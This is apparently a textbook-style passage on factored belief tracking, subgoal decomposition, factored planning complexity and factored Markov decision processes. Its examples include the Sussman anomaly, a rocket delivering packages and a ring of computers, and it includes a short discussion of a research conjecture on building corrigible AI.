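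Some correlations come from a shared influence that changes slowly, as when cars on a freeway all respond to the weather and the amount of traffic. An agent can include the slow variable in every car's cluster and treat the cars as independent given its value. This works well if the variable's present value is a good guide to its recent values, because the recent values produced the correlation. The same method suits nearly decomposable systems, where the state of the whole changes more slowly than the details of its parts. On the water network, overlapping clusters lowered the average error from 0.006 to 0.0015, but the speed-up fell from 31 times to 13 times. The guarantee on old errors also gets weaker, because clusters that share a variable count as a single cluster in the formula for g.

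Occasionally two cars come into strong contact. Boyen and Koller then merge their clusters, track the cars jointly for d steps, and separate them again. The remaining error from the contact falls exponentially with d. If each car has a mixing rate of 0.4, the upper bound on this error shrinks to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of its size at each step, and to less than 1 per cent of its original size after five steps. If each car has 100 possible states, the agent needs a table of 10,000 entries for those five steps, whereas keeping all twenty cars in one cluster in case any two made contact would need a permanent table of 10⁴⁰ entries.

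This works only if the agent notices the contact. It might see a car signal a lane change, or know that its own action caused the contact. Otherwise it can calculate how much error it would make by treating the pair as separate, but that takes a lot of computation.

### When the separate beliefs are exactly right

Without thermometers, the algorithm's belief about each of the three rooms is exactly right at every step, even though it ignores the correlations between them. Pfeffer (2013), in *Sufficiency, Separability and Temporal Probabilistic Models*, found the condition for this. Suppose a variable z depends on x and y. Separate beliefs about x and y are enough to predict z, however correlated x and y are, exactly when the table for z has the form

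P(z | x, y) = w P₁(z | x) + (1 − w) P₂(z | y)

for some weight w between 0 and 1. Pfeffer calls this separability. It is as if only one of x and y influences z on each occasion, though nobody knows which. Each term mentions only one of them, so their correlation drops out of the sum. In the row of rooms, room 2 either keeps its own temperature or takes on that of room 1, unless somebody resets it, and never combines the two.

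With two-valued variables, a simple test is whether changing y has the same effect on the probability of z for both values of x. For example, if room 1 is warm instead of cold, the chance that room 2 will be warm next rises by 0.2 whether room 2 is warm now (from 0.6 to 0.8) or cold (from 0.2 to 0.4).

A staircase lamp with a switch on each floor fails this test as badly as possible. The lamp is on when exactly one switch is up (an exclusive-or), so moving the upstairs switch up turns the lamp on if the downstairs switch is down, and off if the downstairs switch is up. Suppose each switch is up half the time. The lamp is then on half the time if the switches are independent, never if they always match, and always if they always differ. An agent that keeps only a separate belief about each switch can't distinguish these cases. The noisy-OR rule for competing causes also fails the test, because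 a second cause makes less difference when one is already present.

Even with separable tables, the beliefs stop being exact once the agent makes observations. To work out what a reading in room 2 implies about room 1, the agent needs the correlation between the two rooms. Without it, the belief about room 1 ended up at 0.74 instead of 0.755.

*Approximate Separability for Weak Interaction in Dynamic Systems* (Pfeffer, 2012) tested how much this matters. Any table can be written as a mixture of a separable part and a remainder, and the table's degree of separability is the largest share that the separable part can have. A variable that keeps its value with probability at least 0.9, whatever else happens, is at least 90 per cent separable. In averages over 10,000 small models with random tables, separable models had very small errors even with observations, and models that were only 50 per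 cent separable also did well. In models that were not fully separable, most of the error came from ignoring old correlations when carrying beliefs forward to the next time step, which is harmless in separable models. The models had only two clusters, though, so these results are weak evidence about large systems.

Separability can also change which clusters are best. In a network of six variables, u to z, an agent that looked only at the graph would choose the clusters uvw and xyz, which are joined by a single link between w and x. But Pfeffer chose tables in which w and x combine their effects in a way that is far from separable. With those tables, the average error in the probability of u was 0.018 for the clusters uv, wx and yz, compared with 0.038 for uvw and xyz.

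### Where separate tracking breaks down

An agent's old errors can persist in a nearly deterministic world. If a thermometer always reads three degrees too high, the bias never changes, so its mixing rate is zero and the formula gives no limit. If each cluster has two possible values and changes with probability 0.001, the mixing rate is 0.002. With r = q = 2, g is one in a million, and new errors of 0.01 give a limit of 10,000.

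Good observations can sometimes take the place of randomness. An agent that checks its thermometer against an accurate one will soon discover the three-degree error. *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) studies agents that work out their beliefs from only their last few observations and actions. It proves that the error falls exponentially as this memory gets longer, even if some updates don't bring different beliefs closer together. But the proof still assumes that the effect of the starting belief fades exponentially over the observations and actions that actually occur, so either the world or the evidence has to make it fade.

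High connectivity causes a different problem, because any boundary the agent draws between clusters cuts strong links. Each projection then discards more of the correlation between clusters, and the guarantee that old errors shrink becomes very weak. With ten clusters that all influence each other and mixing rates of 0.4, g is 0.04¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴.

Marthi and colleagues raise the practical objections that choosing which correlations to ignore is difficult to automate, and that once the agent has chosen its clusters, more computing time won't make its beliefs more accurate. A particle filter avoids both problems. It represents the belief state by many sample states, moves each one forward at random, and keeps more copies of those that fit the observations. More samples bring the beliefs as close to the exact ones as the agent likes, but they take up memory, and the method can go badly wrong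 if nearly all of them end up alike. Marthi and colleagues instead propose storing the observations and repeatedly resampling past states, recent ones most often. They proved that the time this takes to reach a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the history. Their proof also requires a world in which past states gradually stop affecting the present.

Separate beliefs about each cluster are least reliable for questions that involve several clusters at once. Suppose a hospital has two generators that each fail on 1 per cent of days, always together, because flooding is the only cause. An agent that tracks them separately will be right about each one, but it will put the chance of losing both at 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 100. The KL divergence from the true joint distribution to the agent's is only 0.056 nats, so the average error can be small even when the agent is wrong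 by a factor of a hundred about the event that matters most. Putting both generators in one cluster fixes this, but the agent has to know in advance that somebody will ask about them together.

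## Splitting a goal into subgoals

In classical planning, the simplest version of the problem of deciding what to do, the agent knows exactly what state its world is in and what each action will do. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which give some variables new values. A goal specifies the values of some variables and leaves the others open. A plan is a sequence of actions that takes the world from its present state to one that meets the goal. A subgoal is a condition that the agent pursues because it is part of the goal or a step towards it.

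### What a split can save

Suppose a goal takes 20 actions to reach and the agent has three choices at each step. There are 3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401 possible sequences. If the goal consists of four subgoals that take five actions each, and the agent can tell when it has achieved each one, it can search for them separately, which leaves 4 × 3⁵ = 972 sequences. In general, with k independent subgoals of d steps each and b choices per step, there are k × bᵈ sequences to search instead of bᵏᵈ. With ten subgoals instead of four, there are 2,430 sequences if the agent searches for each subgoal separately and about 7 × 10²³ if it doesn't. A computer that tested a billion sequences a second would need 23 million years to test the larger number.

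The same arithmetic applied to the clicking safe. With actions, splitting the goal saves even more, because an agent that doesn't split it also wastes time trying the same actions in different orders. Suppose each of the four subgoals takes five steps and has three actions of its own. The undivided search then has 12 choices at each of 20 steps, or about 4 × 10²¹ sequences. Four finished five-step plans can be interleaved in almost 12 billion ways, all with the same result.

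### When one subgoal undoes another

In 1987, the computer scientist Richard Korf divided sets of subgoals into three classes.

- **Independent.** Each action affects progress towards only one subgoal. The agent can plan for them in any order and simply join the plans together.
- **Serializable.** There is an order in which the agent can always achieve the next subgoal without undoing an earlier one. Socks and shoes are an example, as long as the socks come first.
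- **Non-serializable.** Whatever the order, the agent sometimes has to undo a subgoal it has already achieved.

Rubik's cube belongs to the last class if putting each piece in its place counts as a subgoal. Turning a face moves eight of the 20 movable pieces, so once 13 pieces are in place, every turn moves at least one of them out. People get round this by memorising sequences of turns that disturb the finished pieces and then restore them. If such a sequence counts as a single action, the subgoals become serializable.

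The best-known small example of interfering subgoals is the Sussman anomaly, named after the computer scientist Gerald Sussman. Blocks A and B are on a table, and block C is on top of A. The agent can move one block at a time, onto the table or onto another block, provided nothing is on top of either block. It wants A on B and B on C.

```
start            goal

                  A
C                 B
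A   B             C
-----            ---
```

Suppose the agent starts with the subgoal "A on B". It moves C to the table and puts A on B. Now it can't move B, because A is on top, so it has to take A off, put B on C and put A back, which brings the total to five moves.

If the agent starts with "B on C" instead, it can achieve that subgoal in one move, since both blocks are clear. But A is now at the bottom of a stack of three. The agent then has to take B off C, move C to the table, put B back on C and put A on B, which again makes five moves in total.

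The shortest plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. The first and third moves serve the subgoal "A on B", and the second serves "B on C". An agent that finds the shortest plan for one subgoal, carries it out and only then considers the other will never find this plan.

The agent could avoid the trouble by moving C to the table before putting B on it, but the subgoal "B on C" gives it no reason to. Whether subgoals interfere therefore depends partly on how the agent plans. The tutorial *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection* calls two subgoals trivially serializable for a class of plans if the agent can turn every plan in that class for one of them into a plan for both by adding to it. If the agent can only add moves at the end, it can't turn the one-move plan "B onto C" into a good plan. If it can also insert moves earlier, it can put "C to the table" before this move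 and "A onto B" after it. Plans that leave more undecided take more work to handle, so the tutorial recommends the most definite kind of plan for which most problems remain trivially serializable.

### The causal graph

Before searching, an agent can use the causal graph of its planning problem to get a first indication of which subgoals might interfere. *Factored Planning* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2006) defines this graph with one node for each variable and two kinds of link. An arrow runs from x to y if some action that changes y requires x to have a particular value and leaves x unchanged. An undirected link joins x and y if some action changes both.

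In their example, a rocket carries packages A and B between two places. Loading or unloading a package requires the rocket to be in the right place, so an arrow runs from the rocket's position to each package. Flying changes the rocket's position and uses up its fuel, so an undirected link joins those two. No link joins the packages:

```
fuel ----- rocket
            /  \
           v    v
  package A      package B
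```

In the Sussman anomaly, by contrast, an agent can move a block only if no other block is on top of it, so the graph has arrows in both directions between every pair of blocks.

The graph depends on what the agent can do as well as on the world. If a crane lifted both packages in one movement, the packages would have a link too. The graph also doesn't show whether two arrows into a variable come from one action with two requirements or from two actions with one requirement each, and these can be very different problems.

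### Planning each part and matching the plans

Factored planning uses this structure to plan for each part of a problem separately and then fit the plans together. *Factored Planning* (Amir and Engelhardt, 2003) describes a method that automatically divides a problem into parts and arranges them in a tree, with as little interaction as possible between neighbours. An ordinary planning program then plans for each part, starting at the leaves of the tree and moving up. Amir and Engelhardt show that planning time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, but at worst exponentially with the size of the largest part and the amount of interaction between parts.

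Brafman and Domshlak's version is simpler, because each variable is a part of its own:

1. Set a limit d on how many times any variable may change, starting with d = 1.
2. For each variable, list every sequence of up to d actions that change it, with every possible timing.
3. Choose one sequence for each variable so that neighbours in the causal graph match. If a package is to be loaded at a certain time, the rocket's sequence must put it in the right place by then.
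4. If no choice works, raise d by one and start again.

The third step resembles message passing in a Bayesian network, and its cost depends on treewidth in the same way. For n variables, the whole procedure takes time proportional to at most

n × (nδa)^(wδ + δ)

where w is the treewidth of the causal graph, with the directions of its arrows ignored, and a is the largest number of actions that change any one variable. The local depth δ is the number of changes that the busiest variable has to make, in the plan that keeps this number lowest.

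Suppose the rocket has to take 100 packages from one place to the other, and starts beside them with a full tank. The plan has 201 actions: 100 loadings, one flight and 100 unloadings. But no variable changes more than twice, so δ is 2, and the treewidth is 1. The formula gives a limit of about 5 × 10¹³, compared with 2 × 10⁴⁸ states. This limit is very loose for such an easy problem, but it grows only as the fifth power of the number of packages.

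If the rocket can carry only one package at a time, it has to make 199 flights and its fuel gauge changes 397 times. The exponent in the formula rises from 4 to more than a thousand, even though the number of packages is the same, because one variable now has to change repeatedly to deliver them all. A hub in the causal graph adds little difficulty to planning if it changes rarely.

Brafman and Domshlak prove that their method has a better worst case than Amir and Engelhardt's, because the earlier method links any two variables that appear in the same action. Suppose a launch requires 29 safety checks. The causal graph has an arrow from each check to the launch, so its treewidth is 1. The earlier method also links the checks to each other, which raises the treewidth to 29.

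Grouping variables can reduce the computation further. Suppose three variables that all affect each other change once, once and six times. If the agent treats them separately, the treewidth is 2 and the local depth is 6, so the exponent is 18. Grouping them into one part lowers the exponent to 8, the total number of changes. An agent that knows roughly how often each variable will change can choose groups that keep this total low.

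This method can produce long plans because it keeps down the number of changes to the busiest variable, not the total number of actions. Brafman and Domshlak show that its plan can have up to n times as many actions as the shortest one. If the causal graph is dense, the method has no advantage over planning for everything at once. Their comparisons all concern worst-case guarantees, but they did note some encouraging signs. For example, plan lengths in the standard competition problems didn't appear to grow faster than the number of variables.

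### Counting only the points of contact

A lorry driver may make fifty turns between two deliveries without anyone else needing to know. The 2006 method counts every turn because each changes the lorry's position. Brafman and Domshlak's *From One to Many* removed the need to count such actions in problems with several cooperating agents. It calls an action internal if it involves only variables that no other agent affects or needs, and public otherwise. Driving is therefore internal, while leaving a package at a depot for another lorry to collect is public. Each public action in an agent's plan is a coordination point.

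Their algorithm searches over the coordination points and leaves the rest to each agent. It first allows every agent one public action, then two, and so on. An agent's proposal consists of a list of public actions and their places in a common order. A set of proposals has to pass two tests:

- **Between agents.** For every shared condition that an action requires, somebody must bring it about beforehand, and nobody may destroy it in the meantime.
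- **Within each agent.** The agent must be able to get from each of its public actions to the next using internal actions alone.

Suppose ten lorries each have 20 possible public actions and need at most two of them. The common order then has 20 places, and each lorry has 76,400 possible proposals. Choosing for all ten together means searching about 10⁴⁹ combinations. If the lorries' interactions form a tree, the algorithm only has to compare the proposals of neighbours, which takes about 50 billion comparisons. With twenty lorries, there are about 10¹¹⁰ combinations, but only 35 times as many comparisons as with ten.

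These figures don't depend on the number of turns between deliveries. In the general result, the time needed for matching is exponential in the product of the interactions' treewidth and the largest number of coordination points any agent needs. The time needed for the internal plans is a separate term that doesn't depend on the treewidth. If the treewidth and the largest number of coordination points stay fixed, and planning for a single agent is easy, the total time grows only polynomially with the number of agents.

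How agents word their commitments can change the treewidth. Suppose a depot needs a package and any of 100 lorries could bring it. The commitment "somebody will bring it by noon" links all 100 lorries, because whether it holds depends on all their proposals. The commitment "lorry 7 will bring it at ten" lets the depot check each lorry separately. Naming the supplier creates more commitments to consider, but Brafman and Domshlak show that it can reduce the treewidth from about the number of agents to 1.

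Brafman and Domshlak acknowledge that their method helps little if one agent's own problem is nearly as big as the whole problem. It suits a world of many small modules, each of which can be complicated to run but needs little coordination with the others.

### Why planning is harder than inference

In 1994, Tom Bylander proved that classical planning is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Planning is therefore at least as hard as the logic puzzles that make exact inference difficult, and most experts believe it is harder. Brafman and Domshlak note in *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2003) that planning is PSPACE-complete even if each action has only one effect.

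These results are about problems in general, but a simple causal graph does not guarantee that an agent's own planning problem is easy, whereas inference in a Bayesian network is easy when the network is a tree.

One reason to split a goal into subgoals is that a plan can be extremely long. Suppose thirty dials stand in a row, each with positions 0 to 3, and all start at 0. A dial moves one position at a time. The first moves freely. Each of the others can move between 0 and 1, or between 2 and 3, only while the dial before it is at 3, and between 1 and 2 only while the dial before it is at 0. To take the second dial from 0 to 3, the agent has to turn the first dial up to 3, back to 0 and up to 3 again. Each further dial roughly doubles the number of moves. The shortest plan for taking the thirtieth dial to 3 has 6,442,450,848 moves.

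The causal graph of this problem is a chain, with a treewidth of 1. In a Bayesian network of the same shape, with four values per variable, belief propagation finds the probabilities for every variable in a few thousand multiplications. The agent can describe its plan briefly, as thirty short procedures that each call the one before, but it still has to make the six billion moves.

Finding a plan can also be hard when every plan is short. Suppose a delivery tram passes through thirty districts, taking either the north or the south street in each, and can't turn back. The driver can deliver each parcel on any of three streets, each in a different district. The problem is to decide whether some route delivers every parcel. Each district corresponds to an unknown that can be true or false, and each parcel to a condition that mentions three of these unknowns, so this is the logic puzzle from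 the discussion of inference in another form. The causal graph has an arrow from the tram to each parcel and no other arrows. *A Refined View of Causal Graphs and Component Sizes* (Bäckström and Jonsson, 2013) uses essentially this construction to show that planning is NP-hard for causal graphs with one centre and many branches.

In a Bayesian network with the tram as the only parent of every parcel, an agent that knows where the tram is can deal with each parcel separately. This is also true at any one moment in the planning problem, but whether each parcel can be delivered depends on the tram's whole route. The tram can be on only 60 streets, but it has 2³⁰ possible routes. A message in belief propagation needs one number for each value of a variable, while a planner has to match whole histories. This is why the local depth δ, which is 30 for the tram, appears in the exponent of Brafman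 and Domshlak's formula.

Hubie Chen and Omer Giménez showed in 2010 that the causal graph guarantees little by itself. If an agent knows nothing else about the problem, it can always decide quickly whether a plan exists only for families of graphs in which every connected piece has at most some fixed number of variables. The world therefore has to consist of small pieces with no links between them, and it is not enough for the graph to be sparse or a tree.

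This theorem rests on an assumption from a specialised branch of complexity theory, and that assumption has no known useful connection to the usual one that P is not equal to NP. Bäckström and Jonsson therefore looked for results that use the standard complexity classes. They proved that planning is NP-hard for many natural families of graphs with pieces of unlimited size, though not for all such families. They concede that analysing a problem by its causal graph alone may have limited value.

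Other facts about the problem can make up the difference. For a directed row, planning is easy if every variable has two values but NP-hard if each has five. The tram problem becomes trivial if the tram can turn back, because it can then visit every street. Many problems that people actually want to solve also have easier subgoals than the worst case suggests. Lipovetzky and Geffner, in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, found that many standard test domains are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. For goals that combine several facts, they use the same simple search to put the facts in order and achieve them one at a time. (Their "width" is a measure of how hard a planning problem is, not the treewidth of a graph.)

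### Planning by dropping constraints

People rarely plan by listing sequences of actions. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a more familiar method in *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory*. The planner ignores most of the constraints, finds a plan that satisfies the hardest ones, and then deals with the rest. Someone visiting their parents for Christmas, for example, books the flight without thinking about how to get to the airport. They can do this because each constraint involves only a few of the trip's hundreds of choices. Being at the airport an hour before take-off depends on when the traveller arrives and when the plane leaves, not on whether they have packed a toothbrush.

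Suppose the trip involves ten choices with ten options each, which makes ten billion possible plans. If the hard constraints involve only the date, the time and the airline, the agent has 1,000 combinations of those to consider. Once it has fixed the flight, it can make the other seven choices one at a time, which adds 70 options.

This works only if the traveller knows which constraints are hard. Wentworth calls a constraint slack if a small change to the plan will probably satisfy it later, and taut if it won't. Getting to the airport is slack, because there are trains, taxis and car parks. Getting a seat on a flight just before Christmas is taut, and someone who leaves it until they reach the airport will probably have to abandon the plan. He therefore recommends starting with the hardest part. If flights take up $800 of a $1,000 holiday budget, there is no point in choosing hotels first.

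The advice changes when the agent doesn't know which part of the problem is hard. In Wentworth's example, someone who knows nothing about rockets wants to put an object into orbit. They think of lifting it with a balloon or dropping it from a very tall tower. Either plan would get the object high enough, but it would then fall back down, so height is the slack constraint and sideways speed is the taut one. The failed plans were useful because they showed which constraint to concentrate on.

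Wentworth uses the term "general-purpose search" for any process that can return a plan for any of a wide range of goals. Such a process can call itself on subgoals. For example, to find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can search for a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento and another from Sacramento to Seattle. To be fast, it also needs heuristics, which are quick estimates of where to look. Wentworth argues that an agent can produce heuristics for new goals by a general method, which is to drop constraints and solve the easier problem that remains.

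His example is a maze. Without the walls, the shortest route from any point to the exit would be a straight line, whose length is easy to calculate. The agent uses this length to estimate the distance still to go in the maze with its walls. At each stage, it extends the partial route with the smallest total of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. Walls can only make a route longer, so the estimate is never too high, and the first complete route the agent finds this way is the shortest.

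On open ground divided into squares, a search that spreads out evenly has to cover 221 squares to be sure of reaching an exit ten squares to the east, while a search guided by the straight-line estimate of the distance to the exit covers 11. In a maze the reduction is smaller, and the agent will try a dead end that points towards the exit before anything else.

Planning programs use the same trick with a different constraint. They often drop the rule that actions undo things, so that any fact that has once been true stays true. In the Sussman anomaly, the agent has three possible first moves:

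| First move | Moves still needed if nothing is undone | Moves really needed |
|---|---|---|
| C to the table | 2 | 2 |
| C onto B | 3 | 3 |
| B onto C | 3 | 4 |

The estimate leads the agent to the right first move, even though it ignores the interference that causes the anomaly. It covers both subgoals together and accounts for A being harder to reach when B is on top of C.

The straight-line estimate works for any start and any exit. Wentworth generalises from this that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not much on the goal, because the same few constraints, such as time and money, limit most of what an agent wants to do. A bounded agent can therefore learn a heuristic once and use it for many goals. But dropping constraints is still subject to the complexity results, and Wentworth doesn't claim otherwise. It helps least when the dropped constraint is what makes the problem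 hard. For the delivery tram, the natural constraint to drop is the rule against turning back. Every parcel can then be delivered from anywhere, so the estimate gives the driver no reason to prefer one street to another.

### Constraints that a subgoal brings with it

Putting B on C too early achieves one subgoal but makes another harder. In 2025, Wentworth and David Lorell argued that avoiding this is part of what it means to pursue something as a subgoal. In their first example, a person cares only about baking a chocolate cake, so they don't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. But suppose they have to go out for cocoa first. If the oven melts while they are out, or they break the eggs in their hurry, the trip has failed in its purpose even if they come back with cocoa. The subgoal of getting cocoa therefore includes an unstated condition that the rest of the baking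 must not become much harder.

The second example is a restaurant, where a chef bakes a cake because a customer has ordered one and the chef wants the restaurant to do well. The chef doesn't know what customers will order tomorrow, so he shouldn't waste ingredients or ruin tools that any of a wide range of dishes might need. Other chefs work there too, so if he uses some of the eggs, he has to put the rest back where the others will look for them or tell them where the eggs are. The unstated conditions now include being predictable and keeping others informed.

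The algorithm for coordinating lorries checks the same condition explicitly, by testing that no agent destroys what another needs before the other has used it. It can do this because it has access to every commitment. A chef doesn't know everyone's commitments, and a bounded agent could not check its plan against every dish that anyone might order. Wentworth and Lorell answer that most subgoals in a restaurant need the same few things, such as clean plates, counter space and money. A chef who leaves plenty of these for the others will rarely get in their way, whatever they are cooking. These resources are the interface between the chefs' tasks, and the saving from splitting up the work depends on that interface being small.

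Arbital's earlier article *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* makes a related point but draws a less encouraging conclusion. It considers a long chain of subgoals that leads to building interstellar probes. An agent working on a subgoal far down the chain already has to avoid damaging all the goals above it. Adding the final goal to that list hardly constrains the task further, since most of the thinking goes into problems such as how to build a factory. If so, an agent that works on a subgoal responsibly is not much freer than one that pursues the final goal.

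Wentworth and Lorell also offer a conjecture about how to make an AI system corrigible, meaning that it doesn't resist when people correct it or shut it down. The chefs avoid obstructing each other because they share a goal, and they might not mind inconveniencing a taxi driver in another city. But if some resources are useful for nearly every goal, an agent that took care to leave them available would seldom obstruct anyone. Wentworth and Lorell suggest building an AI that has no final goal, only the kind of goals that subgoals are. They expect that such a system would keep out of people's way and behave in ways that are easy to understand. They have no proof or experiment to support this, and they present it as a direction for research, starting with a precise mathematical account of the unstated conditions.

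The most serious difficulty is the lack of a final goal. One commenter pictured goals as a graph in which an arrow runs from each subgoal to the goal it serves. If no goal is final, every arrow leads to another goal, so the arrows must form circles, in which the agent wants A for the sake of B and B for the sake of A. The commenter suggested that designers might be able to give an artificial mind such goals, but wasn't sure the idea had merit. A circle has no goal at the top, which is where the conditions in both examples come from. The person fetching cocoa protects the oven because there is a cake to bake, and the chef saves eggs because the restaurant has customers. A list of widely useful resources can replace the top goal while there is enough for everybody. But when two chefs need the last clean counter, somebody has to decide which dish matters more, and the list doesn't rank the dishes.

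## Planning under uncertainty with shared resources

Two chefs who both need the last clean counter have to compare what their dishes are worth, and they may not know when the oven will be free. A Markov decision process can represent both the value of the dishes and the uncertainty about the oven, which classical planning cannot do because it treats a goal as either met or unmet and assumes that every action works. The process consists of states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probabilities of the next state given the current state and action. The agent can see which state it is in, and a policy specifies an action for every state.

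The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at the next step is worth 0.9 now, and a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value function V satisfies

V(x) = maxₐ [ R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′) ]

where the sum runs over all possible next states x′. An agent that knows V only has to look one step ahead, because V already takes account of everything later.

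In a factored Markov decision process, the state is a list of variables, each action has its own dynamic Bayesian network, and the reward is a sum of terms that each depend on a few variables. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) uses the example of an administrator who looks after computers connected in a ring. A working machine stays up with probability 0.95 if the machine before it is working, but only 0.475 if that one has failed. A failed machine rarely recovers by itself. The administrator receives a reward of 1 per step for every working machine and can reboot one machine per step. Modelling thirty machines takes only four probabilities per machine and the rule that rebooting always works, but the value function V has a value for each of the 2³⁰ states.

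### Why the value function is not local

Local transitions and local rewards do not make V a sum of local functions. Suppose there are just two machines, with no connection between them. Each earns 1 per step while it works, and a working machine never fails. One technician can repair one broken machine per step. With γ = 0.9, the values are

- both working: 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20
- one broken: 1 + 0.9 × 20 = 19
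- both broken: 0 + 0.9 × 19 = 17.1

The first breakdown lowers V by 1 and the second lowers it by 1.9, because the second machine has to wait for the technician. If V were the sum of one function for each machine, every breakdown would lower it by the same amount. Neither machine directly affects the other, so their values are linked only by the technician's time.

The value function can also fail to be local even when the agent has nothing to decide. In the ring, a machine's chance of working ten steps from now depends on the ten machines before it, for the same reason that correlations spread along a row of rooms. With no reboots, V would still be a sum of functions of one machine each if the tables were separable in Pfeffer's sense, but they aren't. A neighbouring machine's failure lowers a working machine's chance of working at the next step by 0.475, but lowers a failed machine's chance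 by only about 0.02.

Guestrin and colleagues describe a problem in which the exact value function is as complicated as possible. The agent earns a reward of 1 per step while all n switches are on. It can turn on a switch only if all the earlier switches are on, and doing so turns the earlier ones off. The agent therefore has to count up in binary. With thirty switches, it needs about a billion steps to get from all off to all on, and every state has a different value.

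In 1997, Michael Littman proved that deciding whether a factored problem of this kind has a good enough policy is EXPTIME-complete. Any algorithm that solves every such problem must therefore take exponential time on some of them. This result is stronger than the results for inference and classical planning because it does not depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

### Adding up local value functions

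Guestrin and colleagues approximate V by a weighted sum of functions that each involve only a few variables:

V(x) ≈ w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + w_k h_k(x)

For the ring of computers, the simplest choice is a constant plus one function for each machine, equal to 1 if the machine is working and 0 if it isn't. A person chooses the functions, and the algorithm finds the weights. Its main tool is a linear program, a problem of minimising a weighted sum of unknowns subject to inequalities that are also weighted sums. Here the agent minimises the average of V over all states, subject to

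V(x) ≥ R(x, a) + γ Σ P(x′ | x, a) V(x′)

for every state x and every action a. Any function that satisfies all these inequalities is at least as large as the true value function everywhere. The smallest one is the true value function itself, provided that some choice of weights can produce it.

For the two machines with one technician, the program gives a constant of 18 and a weight of 1 for each working machine. The approximate values are then 20 with both machines working, 19 with one and 18 with none. Only the last is wrong, since the true value is 17.1. An agent that uses these values to look one step ahead will still repair a broken machine whenever there is one, so its policy is optimal.

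The linear program has few unknowns but a huge number of inequalities. With thirty machines and 31 actions (30 reboots and doing nothing), there are about 33 billion. Guestrin and colleagues shrink it in three steps:

1. **Look ahead locally.** The expected next value of a function of one machine depends only on that machine, the one before it and the action. Every inequality is therefore a sum of small functions.
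2. **Combine the inequalities.** For each action, all the inequalities hold if the worst one does. The agent needs to ensure only that the largest value of (right side − left side), over all states, is at most zero.
3. **Eliminate variables.** Variable elimination can find this largest value one machine at a time, by taking maxima instead of sums. The weights are still unknown at this stage, so the algorithm writes each elimination step into the linear program as a few extra unknowns and inequalities.

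The new program has exactly the same solutions for the weights as the old one. With the best elimination order, its size is exponential only in the treewidth of the graph that links variables appearing together in any of the small functions. The small functions include those the agent chose, so a richer approximation can require much more computation.

For four machines, the method makes the program bigger, with 204 equations and inequalities instead of 80. But for a ring of n machines, the number grows in proportion to n² with the method and n × 2ⁿ without it.

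### How well it worked

Guestrin and colleagues solved problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. For the ring, they measured the running time of a related algorithm, which repeatedly improves a policy and uses the same method to shrink its linear programs. The time grew roughly as (n × number of actions)^1.5. With n machines there are n + 1 actions, so doubling the number of machines multiplied the time by about eight, while it squared the number of states. The simpler method described above was considerably faster, so it could use functions of three neighbouring machines, which gave better policies.

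The researchers could compute the true optimum only for networks of up to ten machines. In a ring of eight, using functions of neighbouring pairs of machines, the estimated values were off by about 10 per cent, but the resulting policy lost 6 per cent of the best possible value. In a star-shaped network with one server and up to six clients, the estimates were off by 12 per cent, but the policy still achieved the best possible value. A policy can be good even when the estimated values are inaccurate, because it depends only on how they rank the actions.

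For larger networks, an agent can check its approximate values by using variable elimination again to find the largest difference between the two sides of the equation for V. The policy's loss is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times this difference. The researchers found that the difference grew very slowly with the size of the network, but with their discount factor of 0.95 the multiplier is 38, so a large loss is possible even when the difference is small. For the two machines with one technician, the largest difference is 0.9 and the bound on the loss is 16.2, although the actual loss is zero.

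Guestrin and colleagues chose test problems they believed were nearly decomposable, citing Simon as a reason to expect such problems. In networks where many machines could affect one central machine, the running time with ordinary tables grew exponentially. But in this version of the problem, the central machine received a message from only one other machine at a time, so storing the tables as rules that mention only the sender reduced the running time to a polynomial.

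A competing program called Apricodd stores V as a diagram of questions about the variables, with one value at the end of each path. On the counting problem with n switches, its running time grew exponentially because there are 2ⁿ different values to store. The weighted sum needed only n + 1 functions and still produced an optimal policy. A simple approximation can therefore be enough to choose the best actions even when the exact value function is very complicated.

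### Subsystems that pay each other

The linear program still needs one planner that knows the whole system. *Distributed Planning in Hierarchical Factored MDPs* (Guestrin and Gordon, 2013) divides the work among local planners. Its example is a car engine with three subsystems: fuel injection, engine control and speed control. Fuel injection and engine control share an oxygen sensor reading, while engine control and speed control share the engine's power. Each planner knows how its own internal variables change, but treats the variables that other subsystems control as if it could set them itself.

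The subsystems form a tree, arranged like the cliques of a junction tree. Neighbours exchange two kinds of message:

- **Flows** go up the tree. They report how often a planner's current policies would give each value to the shared variables, and how much reward those policies would earn.
- **Rewards** go down the tree. They set a payment for each value of the shared variables, which one side receives and the other side pays.

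Each planner then solves its own small decision problem with the payments included. If two neighbours' plans require different values of a shared variable, the next round of messages changes the payments.

Guestrin and Gordon work through a small example, which one can picture as a boiler and a greenhouse. Running the boiler costs 3 per step. A warm greenhouse earns 10 per step, but it will be warm at the next step only if the boiler is on now and a valve is open. The discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is always to run the boiler and open the valve, which earns 7 per step once the greenhouse is warm. The algorithm finds it as follows:

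1. With no payments, the boiler's planner sees only a cost and keeps the boiler off. The greenhouse's planner assumes that the boiler is always on.
2. Their flows disagree, so the algorithm introduces a large payment from the greenhouse to the boiler for every step the boiler is on. Now the boiler's planner wants it always on, and the greenhouse's planner wants it always off.
3. From these four policies, the algorithm works out a payment of 9. The boiler's planner gains 6 per step by running it. The greenhouse's planner pays 9 for warmth that will earn 10 one step later, which is worth 9 now.

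At this payment, the two planners' values add up to the exact value of every state:

| State | Boiler's value | Greenhouse's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler off, greenhouse cold | 54 | 0 | 54 |
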